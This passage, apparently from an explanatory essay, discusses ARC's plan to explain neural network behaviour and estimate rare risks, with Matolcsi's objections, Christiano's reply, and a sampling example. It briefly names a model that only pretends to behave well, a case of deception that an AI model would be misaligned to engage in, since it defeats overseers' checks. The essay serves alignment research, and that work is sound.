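David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, puts the ambitious plan's chance of success at roughly zero. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he doubts even the first bet. He cites the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of four, there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for why it would be. ARC therefore had to hold that either the conjecture is false or everyone had missed the reason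 it is true.

Matolcsi worried more about facts that a network learns from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occur together in its training text. The full reason lies in American political history, which no explanation of the network could include, so the explanation has to treat the pairing as a brute fact. But if it can also treat the model's good behavior on request as a brute fact, it gives no protection against a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts could be left unexplained. A search for the deepest explanation might also look for connections that the network never made. For example, a network may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and the search might needlessly derive the theory of gravity to explain both.

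Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, including how much worse a chess program does without its queen. It accepts facts without explanation only if they are about the data, and it prefers simpler ones. For example, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the network. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts about the data would not settle on it. This answer is better than ARC's previous one, but Christiano acknowledges that it makes the plan more ambitious. ARC must also decide which facts about the data to include, a problem it has worked on much less.

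The estimator would then use the training data only to learn what the world is like. Winer argues that sampling is safe for this purpose because, although training may have shaped the network to look good to us, nothing has shaped the world that way. For instance, a network might do something dangerous whenever its input exceeds 3. Its inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0, but the estimator doesn't know the average. The true risk is 0.135 per cent, so a hundred observed inputs will most likely include no dangerous one. But the estimator can use them to find the average to within about 0.1 and calculate a risk between 0.10 and 0.19 per cent. This calculation assumes a bell curve. If the inputs have fat tails, as Duede warns that many real quantities do, it could badly underestimate the danger.

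Researchers also don't know how much of a trained network's behaviour has a compact explanation. ARC allows the explanation to be as large as the network, and argues that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than a description of its own size could hold. The estimator must check case by case whatever has no structure. If most of a network's accuracy came from a vast number of unrelated details, the estimator would do little better than sampling even if ARC's conjecture were true. The 432-parameter network is small enough that researchers should be able to tell whether its accuracy comes from structure or from many unrelated details, but so far they can't.
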